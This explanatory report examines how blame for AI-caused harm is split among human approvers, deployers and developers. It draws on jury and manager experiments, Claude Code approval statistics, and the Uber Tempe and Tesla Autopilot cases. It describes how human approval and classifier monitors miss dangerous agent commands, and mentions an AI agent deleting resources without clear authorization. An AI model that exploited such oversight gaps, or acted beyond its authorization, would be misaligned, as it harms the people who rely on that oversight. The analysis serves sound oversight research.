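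These verdicts give an approver who wants to avoid blame a reason to accept the AI's proposals. If she accepts one that proves harmful, she is blamed about as much as someone who made the same mistake without AI. If she rejects one that proves correct, the AI's advice becomes evidence against her. The incentive is weaker where refusing does little damage. An engineer who refuses to delete an unused storage volume costs her employer some storage fees, but a patient can die if a radiologist dismisses a correct warning.

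#### What changed the verdicts

When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were mistaken reduced the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. But a lawyer could also use the error rate against an approver, by arguing that anyone who knew it should have checked more carefully.

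The radiologist's workflow also mattered. The follow-up study *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gave 282 participants a case in which the AI correctly flagged the bleeding but the radiologist still missed it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 percent sided with the patient. When the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9 percent did, even though the radiologist had missed the bleeding both times.

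An approver could similarly write down her own view before opening the AI agent's proposal. This would work for a doctor or a loan officer, who has a case to assess, but an engineer often has nothing to assess until the agent proposes a command. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading protects the doctor when the AI misses the abnormality too, which is closer to approving a bad proposal.

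#### Following advice and overriding it

An earlier experiment seemed to show that following AI advice protects doctors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. In the scenario, an AI system advised a doctor to give a cancer patient either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

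Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults. The average ratings of the doctor's decision, where higher means more reasonable, were:

| Dose the patient received | Doctor and AI | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Doctor followed the AI | 5.77 | 5.45 |
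| Standard | Doctor overrode the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Doctor followed the AI | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Doctor overrode the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, a doctor who followed the AI scored 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose by overriding it. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points. The pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but the advantage shrank by about two thirds. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or differences in recruitment and wording may explain the change. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein says that people's perceptions of AI, and how those perceptions affect human liability, are evolving quickly.

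Neither experiment included a doctor working without AI, so the gap could be a reward for following the AI, a penalty for overriding it, or both. Bernstein's study did include such a doctor, and its verdicts suggest that most of the gap is a penalty for overriding. If so, having followed the AI's recommendation would be a weak defence for an approver, even though overriding it is strong grounds for blame.

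Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice (6.03) than to reject it (5.31). Professional colleagues may therefore judge an approver more leniently than the public does, but still fault her for overriding the machine.

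### When people blame the machine more

In experiments on self-driving cars, people often blame the machine more than a human driver. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read six stories in which a driving mistake caused a crash. The driver was sometimes a human and sometimes the car itself. Participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes, in both simple and complex situations.

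The result reverses, however, when a human and a car share the driving and both make mistakes. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars. In the 198-person study, each participant judged only one kind of driver, so nobody had to divide blame between a person and a machine.

The form of the question can also affect whom people blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a set of experiments on authorities and subordinates, warns that asking about two parties together may prompt people to compare them and so change the ratings. Bernstein's jurors, by contrast, could decide only whether the radiologist was liable, and could not choose the company that made the AI.

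The human's involvement and knowledge explain more of the disagreement. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick) compared human drivers and soldiers with people who left the task to an autonomous car or a robot soldier. Participants blamed the person who did the task more than the person who handed it over. When the human was less involved, or did not know about the programming that led to the harm, participants shifted blame to others. An approver is less involved than a driver, but more involved than a passenger because the system needs her consent each time.

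*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Blame depended on which of them had violated a norm, and blaming one lowered the blame on the other. This fits the bank story, where the AI scored highest when it alone had decided to commit a crime. It may also explain why the nurse fared badly, since participants may have assumed that a nurse who can stop a wrong decision ought to.

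Together, these experiments imply that onlookers will blame an approver most if they are told that she knew of the danger, could have refused and was supposed to check. They will blame her less if they are told that the screen hid the danger and that someone else broke a rule. An accident report that says only "a human approved the action" lets readers assume that the approval was informed.

### Is blame a useful signal?

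In their opinion article Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that institutions should treat public blame of AI systems as evidence about what went wrong. They agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible. But they think that dismissing blame of the AI as scapegoating throws away information, and they sort it into three kinds of complaint:

- People who say they don't know how the system works point to a lack of transparency.
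- People who say they couldn't change what the system decided point to an organization that gave it too much authority.
- People who say the system should never have been able to do such a thing point to a breach of shared moral or safety standards.

One of their examples is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, which alleges that an algorithm with a 90 percent error rate denied elderly patients care that their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. If the public blames the algorithm and the company says its reviewers decided, the complaints at least give investigators a reason to ask how much those reviewers could change the algorithm's decisions.

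Killoran and Park offer no new data, but the experiments partly test whether blame is a good diagnostic signal. If it is, it should change when the underlying failure changes, and sometimes it does. In the triage study, the IT staff and the board received more blame when the system was badly designed, and in the bank story, the AI received more blame when it chose the crime.

However, ratings of the triage AI did not change when the nurse lost control or when the design was bad, which are the failures that complaints about an AI are supposed to reveal. In the bank story, participants blamed the developer about as much for skipping safety tests as for ignoring their results, although the two failures need different remedies. How much people blame someone also depends partly on what they have been told. Bernstein's jurors changed their verdicts when they learned the AI's error rate, although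 the radiologist's conduct was the same.

These experiments mostly measured how much people blamed, whereas Killoran and Park propose to read what people say, so the matter remains unsettled. The closest evidence comes from the explanations that participants wrote in the first bank-hacking experiment. About 26 percent of them mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20 percent the AI's autonomy and 18 percent the breaking of norms. Such answers explain why someone seems guilty, but an engineer could not use them to decide what to repair. To test the proposal properly, researchers would need to collect complaints about accidents with known causes and check whether the type of complaint predicts the cause.

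The most useful complaint an approver can make is that they lost control. If several approvers say they had no time to read the proposals, their employer can check the logs and change the workload. But an approver who has just let through a disastrous deletion also has a strong personal reason to say this, so the complaint should lead to an investigation rather than be accepted as proof.

### What vignettes cannot show about managers and courts

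Carro and Lagnado paid participants less than a pound each to read a story and answer questions. The participants had never met Henry and lost nothing if they judged him unfairly. A manager judging an approver has worked with her, may still need her, and may have set the workload that made her careless. Blaming her can protect the manager, an incentive that participants in these experiments did not have.

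Blame ratings also don't measure what penalty people want, since someone who gives an approver 87 out of 100 may not want her dismissed. The experiments don't show whether people still want to blame humans when they can blame a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the United States, Japan and Germany, suggests that they do. Its participants held AI systems morally responsible to a considerable degree, but they blamed a team of a human and a robot about as much as a team of two humans.

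The bank story begins with "Investigations confirmed", but in real cases the facts are rarely settled at the start. Amazon has still not said whether anyone authorized the deletion by Kiro, and a manager or judge would have to establish that before deciding who was at fault. Experiments that supply the facts leave out this stage, when a company with better access to the evidence has the greatest advantage over its employee.

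Courts differ from vignettes in other ways. As Tobia and colleagues point out, most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, and real jurors hear opposing experts. Jurors also discuss the case before reaching a verdict. The German doctors in the 2023–24 study came from four academic hospitals and may have had less courtroom experience than court-appointed experts.

Researchers have little to compare the mock verdicts with until courts decide more real cases, which are only beginning to arrive. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning.

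## How approvers check AI work and see their own responsibility

Experiments with people who review or supervise AI systems suggest that whether an approver checks what she approves and accepts responsibility for it depends heavily on conditions the deployer controls, such as how it describes the AI, which choices it gives her and how many requests it sends her. Onlookers tend to assume that she has done both.

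### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

Some companies give AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organization chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent called Heath Ledger in a finance department. It matches invoices to orders and recommends whether to pay each invoice, but it cannot release a payment until a human manager, the approver, signs off.

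The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 percent said their company listed AI agents on a chart of this kind. The researchers then invited the managers to an experiment, and the analysis covers 813 of them. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents (job descriptions or budgets) in which the researchers had planted errors. Managers in the same field saw identical documents, but the stated author varied. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

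On average, the label had no significant effect on how well managers found errors. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts, the "AI employee" label cut error detection by about 16 percent compared with the "AI tool" label, according to Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the July version of the paper. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version, gives 17 percent and reports that the share of these managers who requested a further review rose from 50 to 72 percent.

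The managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system. In the same subgroup, the "AI employee" label lowered the managers' own share by about nine points and raised the AI's by about eight, compared with the "AI tool" label. In a March draft that the researchers marked as preliminary, these managers assigned 51 points to themselves and 19 to the AI under the "AI tool" label, so they still held themselves more accountable than the AI after the shift.

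Wiles told Dunham that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think of it as their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve had made it. One manager in the study worked with an agent named Kevin, and Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that people there would say "Kevin made a mistake" when something went wrong. Delegation alone doesn't explain the result, because the subgroup of managers who believed a human subordinate had written the documents showed no comparable decline. Wiles suggests that managers assume their company would not have assigned them a bad AI employee.

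#### Did the managers pass the work on to avoid blame?

Wiles describes managers' requests for further review as "kicking it down the road". In a passage that Heil quotes, the paper also offers avoiding blame as a motive, because a second review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". If the document later causes trouble, the manager can point to somebody else's signature as well.

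A more charitable reading is that some managers may have asked for a second review because they realized they had checked badly. Almost every manager asked when the review was free, so the researchers used a version in which asking could win or lose reward tickets. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. According to the March draft, managers with the "AI tool" label caught only about 41 percent of the errors on average, so asking was often the better bet. The draft also shows that in the subgroup, the "AI employee" label made managers' decisions about asking match their performance more often.

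The experiment ended before a second review, so it can't show whether one would have made up for the weaker first review. At Starbucks Korea, seven approvals did not make up for unopened files.

Managers' own accounts of how carefully they check AI work may not help much either. In the survey, 66 percent of managers at companies with AI agents on their charts said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59 percent of managers elsewhere. Yet the "AI employee" label weakened checking only in the first group.

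#### Why the subgroup result needs caution

If about 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had roughly 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. With groups this small, a few unusually careful or careless managers can noticeably change an average.

Researchers who compare many subgroups will also find some differences by chance. They can guard against this by announcing beforehand which subgroup they will examine. This study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes but does not mention organization charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public, and Heil writes that this split was not the primary one the researchers had registered. They did have a theoretical reason for it, since a label should matter more where the company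 treats it as real.

In the March draft, the difference between the two kinds of company was statistically clear for requests for review (p < 0.01) and fairly clear for error detection (p < 0.05). For accountability, it was significant only at the 10 percent level, which many researchers would not count as a finding.

Even if the effect is real, listing AI agents on the chart may not be the cause. Companies that list them tend to be larger, and more of their respondents were lower-level managers. The researchers checked company size, daily AI use and working in the technology industry, and found that none of these reproduced the whole pattern, but they do not report the same check for seniority. A company would have to run a test with its own staff to learn whether its labels weaken checking.

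#### Giving every agent an owner

Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who will answer for what it does wrong. Matthew Kropp, a co-author from the Boston Consulting Group's research institute, told Fortune (2026) that "there can't actually be accountability for an AI", because nobody can hire it, fire it or review its performance.

Naming an owner would stop managers from blaming Kevin, but it could also create a moral crumple zone if the owner can't change the agent's permissions or reduce the number of requests. The managers' answers show how easily people overlook the organization's responsibility. With the "AI tool" label, they assigned an average of 59 points of accountability to themselves and only about five to their leaders, according to the March draft. The question did not list the AI's developer by name.

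### Supervising a drone with one option left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied people whose choices an AI system had restricted. Each of the 274 participants watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone that flew by itself until it ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

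An AI system greyed out the actions that it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one available. In the first nine rounds, it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's from 1 to 7.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash, which fits the knowledge and control conditions for moral responsibility. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so a single real alternative seems to have been enough to preserve people's sense of responsibility.

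The group with one action also decided faster and more accurately. The gain in accuracy was built into the experiment, because the only action left was always right in the nine rounds that counted. Faas and colleagues did not test an AI that sometimes left only a wrong action, which is when an approver most needs to check.

Participants felt less responsible, but they did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. They held the developer about equally responsible in all four groups. The abstract reports no change in how responsible they held the AI, although the statistical tests found a difference between the groups with one and six actions. Participants did not rate the deployer, the company operating the drone, so the experiment does not show whether they would have blamed it.

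In the last round, no action could have saved the drone. Participants with several actions to choose from still felt more responsible than those with one, presumably because they believed that a better choice would have prevented the crash. An approver can therefore feel guilty about a harm she couldn't have prevented, so an investigator shouldn't treat her guilt as evidence of fault.

#### What this means for "approve" and "reject"

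A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" closely resembles the version with one available action, where participants could accept or refuse the AI's choice. By analogy, an approver who sees such a screen all day may come to feel that the decisions are the machine's. Onlookers may still hold the approver responsible. In the hospital triage experiment, participants held the nurse responsible whenever she had any control over the system.

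But refusing has different consequences in the two cases. A participant who rejected every action left the drone in trouble, which is probably why people did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. An engineer who rejects the deletion of a storage volume keeps the data and can investigate later, so she has a real choice. It becomes a pseudo-choice if her manager expects her to clear the queue by evening, or if the agent can't continue with urgent work until she agrees.

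A deployer could give the approver another option, such as a button that asks the agent for a reversible alternative. For the storage volume, the agent might move the data to an archive for 30 days before deleting it. The drone experiment suggests that one such option could affect how responsible the approver feels, but only if it works. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add useless options so that people appear to have a choice. That would make an approver feel responsible, and look responsible to others, without giving her more control.

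The participants were not experts in supervising drones, and no real drone crashed. An engineer who knows the system and could lose her job may feel responsible even with two buttons. The experiment also measured feelings only after ten short rounds, whereas an approver may see hundreds of requests in a week.

### How often users approve a coding agent's requests

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, gives better evidence on volume. It reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to carry out an action from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers.

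This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 500 were harmful, a perfect approver would still accept 99.8 percent of all requests. Judging whether people are checking requires knowing how many of the harmful requests they stop.

Anthropic also tested this, and the blog Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands they saw, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not fall as the session went on.

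Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. The decline from 17 to 5 percent fits that description. But testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even when fresh, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. They may not have recognized the danger from what the screen showed, or they may have trusted the agent from the start. Breaks and shorter shifts would not solve either problem.

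Users treat plans differently from individual requests, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before longer tasks. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, but the two rejection rates would differ even if users read everything with the same care, because people also reject plans when they prefer another approach, whereas there is usually little to dislike about a command that lists the files in a folder.

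Approving the plan doesn't fully replace checking the steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An engineer who approves a sensible plan to reduce storage costs may not have seen that one step deletes customer records.

#### Removing the approver or supporting her

Anthropic responded to its findings by making "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, the classifier checks the agent's commands, and the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more proposed code changes. The results still support the decision, because a check that stops 89 percent of dangerous commands is much safer than one that stops 14 percent. Auto mode also changes who can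 be blamed. If the classifier lets a deletion through, there may be no user who approved it, and attention is more likely to turn to the company that built the classifier and the company that switched it on.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for better support for the people who oversee agents. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments and show users the information they need to understand the agent's actions. They want deployers to rotate staff, teach them to notice fatigue and make sure they keep practising the skills they are supposed to check. The last proposal responds to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice the human operator gets, and the less prepared she is when the machine fails.

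These proposals can be combined with an automatic filter. A classifier could handle routine commands and send the approver only those that are irreversible or unclear, giving her more time for each. But she might trust the filter and assume that anything it sends her is nearly safe. Deployers would need to measure how many harmful commands people stop under the new arrangement, as Anthropic did under the old one.

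### How many harmful actions a careful approver misses

Even a careful approver will let some harmful actions through if she sees enough proposals. Suppose that an AI agent sends her 200 a day, that one in 500 is harmful, and that she catches 80 percent of the harmful ones. The number she misses per day is the number of proposals, times the share that are harmful, times the share of those that she fails to catch:

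200 × 1/500 × 0.20 = 0.08

She therefore lets a harmful action through about once every 12.5 working days. If she catches 95 percent, the result is 0.02 a day, or one every 50 working days. The same calculation gives these results for other approvers:

| Share of harmful proposals caught | Average time between misses | Misses in a year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 working days | 5 |
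| 80% | 12.5 working days | 20 |
| 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers | 2.9 working days | 86 |
| 0%, because she never looks | 2.5 working days | 100 |

The numbers for proposals and harms are invented, and real harms range from a lost test file to a lost customer database. The calculation also assumes that the approver's catch rate stays the same however many proposals she sees. The Claude Code results suggest that it falls as proposals increase, in which case doubling the proposals would more than double the misses.

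The developer can reduce the misses as effectively as the approver can. If the agent made one harmful proposal in 2,000 instead of one in 500, an approver who catches 80 percent of them would miss one every 50 working days. At the original rate of one in 500, she would have to raise her catch rate to 95 percent to get the same result.

#### Why outcomes are a poor basis for punishment

Suppose the deployer dismisses anyone who approves a harmful action. If harmful proposals arrive at random, even an approver who catches 95 percent of them has a more than 99 percent chance of letting at least one through within a year. The deployer would eventually dismiss nearly all its approvers, including the best ones.

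Over shorter periods, who gets punished depends largely on luck. In two working weeks, the approver who catches 95 percent of harmful proposals has about an 18 percent chance of missing at least one, while the approver who catches 80 percent has about a 45 percent chance of missing none. A manager who looks only at those two weeks could punish the better approver and praise the worse one.

The number of accidents also depends on workload. If one proposal in 500 is harmful, an approver who catches 80 percent of harmful proposals and reviews 20 proposals a day misses one every 125 working days on average. A colleague who catches 95 percent but reviews 200 a day misses one every 50. If the deployer compares them by the number of accidents, it punishes the more accurate approver for the workload it gave her.

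#### The approver who never looks

None of this excuses an approver who clicks "approve" without reading, because she has made no effort to prevent harm. In the example, she lets through 100 harmful actions a year, while a careful colleague who makes a real effort to catch them still lets through five.

Punishing approvers only after harm occurs can also fail to catch her. If one proposal in 50,000 is harmful, she will approve one harmful proposal a year on average, and she has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a year without an accident. She is just as careless in a year without an accident, but a deployer that waits for harm before acting will leave her in place.

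A fairer approach is to judge how the approver checks. The deployer could occasionally insert test proposals that look harmful but can't do damage, and count how many she stops. It would also have to count the good proposals she rejects, since anyone can stop every harmful action by rejecting everything. The time she spends on each request is a less reliable measure. In the drone experiment, the people who decided fastest were also the most accurate, because the AI had left them only the right answer.

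The deployer also has to ask whether the approver had time to check each proposal. If she has no other work and gets two hundred proposals in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each. That is enough to read most commands and to open a storage volume before agreeing to delete it. If she has to fit the approvals into one hour alongside her main job, she has 18 seconds for each, and she would have to skip many or approve them without checking. She could still be at fault if she told nobody that she had stopped reading, but the manager who allowed her one hour would share the blame.

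## Driver, operator and manufacturer after the Uber and Tesla crashes

Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee each sat at the wheel of a car that was steering itself. They were supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, rather than approve individual actions. Vasquez's car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and McGee's killed a young woman beside a parked car in Florida in 2019. Both had only seconds to react, whereas an approver usually has longer to think.

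The cases still matter because investigators, prosecutors and a jury had to divide fault between a person overseeing a machine and the company behind it. The public may also judge people who approve a machine's actions similarly to people who supervise it, as participants in the hospital triage experiment did.

Uber developed and deployed the self-driving system and employed Vasquez. Tesla developed and sold the system McGee was using, but he was a customer in his own car, and no deployer set his working conditions.

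### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

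The SUV's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classified her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
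| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the SUV's path |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown object", now partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path and recognized an emergency |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It kept treating Herzberg as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane, although its earlier readings showed her moving across the road. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its human operators to watch for them.

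#### Two braking systems that did not brake

Uber had limited how its software could respond to an emergency. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second before acting, because Uber worried that the car would brake violently in response to false alarms. If it could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked up to a set limit. Otherwise, it sounded a warning, slowed gently and relied on the operator to intervene. In Tempe the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have stopped the SUV in time, since it needed about 2.1 seconds, but it would have reduced the speed at which it hit Herzberg.

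The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research in Britain got a similar one on a test track, using a dummy with a bicycle.

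#### The operator and her employer

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, which police identified as *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's information, but its data showed no interaction.

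Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then gave both jobs to the driver and provided the tablet to make recording easier. This let Uber run more cars, but it increased the driver's workload and removed someone who would probably have noticed a driver watching a television show.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's disciplinary policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber knew that operators were using their phones and could easily have found out how many by checking the footage. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage. She had completed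 the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had given her a performance award.

### What the NTSB found and whom prosecutors charged

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a machine less closely as it proves reliable. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

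More than half of the NTSB's 19 findings concern Uber's decisions or the changes the company made after the crash, although the probable cause alone gives the impression that the board mainly blamed Vasquez. The board described her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber should have expected that some operator would eventually stop watching, even if it couldn't know which one. Vasquez was still at fault, because she broke a rule she had learned in training and started streaming before the SUV reached a public road.

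The legal outcome was more one-sided. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for charging Uber, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. That November, prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the driver, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

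Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she had more control over whether she used her phone than Elish's operators had over their instruments. But she had no control over the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the lack of a second operator in the car.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the delay from its own. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The software took months to develop, but Uber could have kept the second operator and checked its camera footage before the crash.

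### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed to traffic, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, adds that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people.

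Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective in three ways:

- Tesla did not use location data to prevent drivers from switching Autopilot on where it was unsuitable, such as the road where McGee crashed.
- Autopilot checked for the driver's hands on the wheel and did not use a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road.
- Automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane.

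They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately, and showed the jury statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about what its cars could do. Tesla objected that Musk had been talking about future technology. The NTSB had warned in its Tempe report that names such as "Autopilot" can add to public confusion about how much a car can do by itself.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that McGee had neither read nor followed its warnings.

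The point about the accelerator is a good answer to the claim about braking, because a car that overrides its driver's foot creates other dangers. It answers the claims about location and monitoring less well. McGee might not have reached for his phone if self-steering had been disabled on that road, or if a camera had detected him looking away on earlier drives. Nobody can be certain of this, so the jury had to judge what he would probably have done.

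Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on Autopilot. The judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find the design defective and sent their case to trial.

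### How a third of the fault became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. Lawyers call it apportionment of fault when a court divides responsibility between parties, usually in percentages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury still had to determine his share to set Tesla's.

The jury valued the harm at $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's family, or $129 million in total. Each party's share of the compensation is the total multiplied by its percentage of the fault:

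Tesla: $129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

McGee: $129 million × 0.67 = $86.43 million

The judgment makes Tesla pay only its own share, so each percentage point of fault costs it $1.29 million. The plaintiffs can't collect McGee's share from Tesla, even if he settled for much less than that share.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. The punitive damages applied only to Tesla, and its percentage of fault did not reduce them:

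$42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

News reports round this to $243 million. Compensation makes up less than a fifth of it.

Juries don't explain punitive awards, but Missy Cummings, a robotics expert who testified for the plaintiffs, suggested on a Bloomberg podcast that this jury was responding to a cover-up of crash data. Tesla denies any cover-up and notes that the judge had found no bad faith. But in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case, according to Electrek. If Cummings is right, the $200 million award partly reflects what Tesla did after the crash and is a poor measure of what the jury thought of Autopilot's design.

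#### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the 11th Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla.

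Tesla's supporters have focused their objections on the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues that Florida allows them only on clear and convincing proof of misconduct comparable to manslaughter. The plaintiffs took the case to trial on strict liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The group also cites a 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case.

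The foundation also argues that punitive damages are inappropriate because the jury put most of the fault on McGee. This is less convincing, because a company can behave recklessly and still contribute less to a particular crash than a driver who isn't looking at the road.

Tesla also wants the court to reduce any punitive damages that it allows. It argues that Florida caps them at three times the compensation it owes, and that the US Constitution limits them here to no more than that compensation. If the jury's figures for compensation and fault stand, the possible results are:

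| Decision on punitive damages | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
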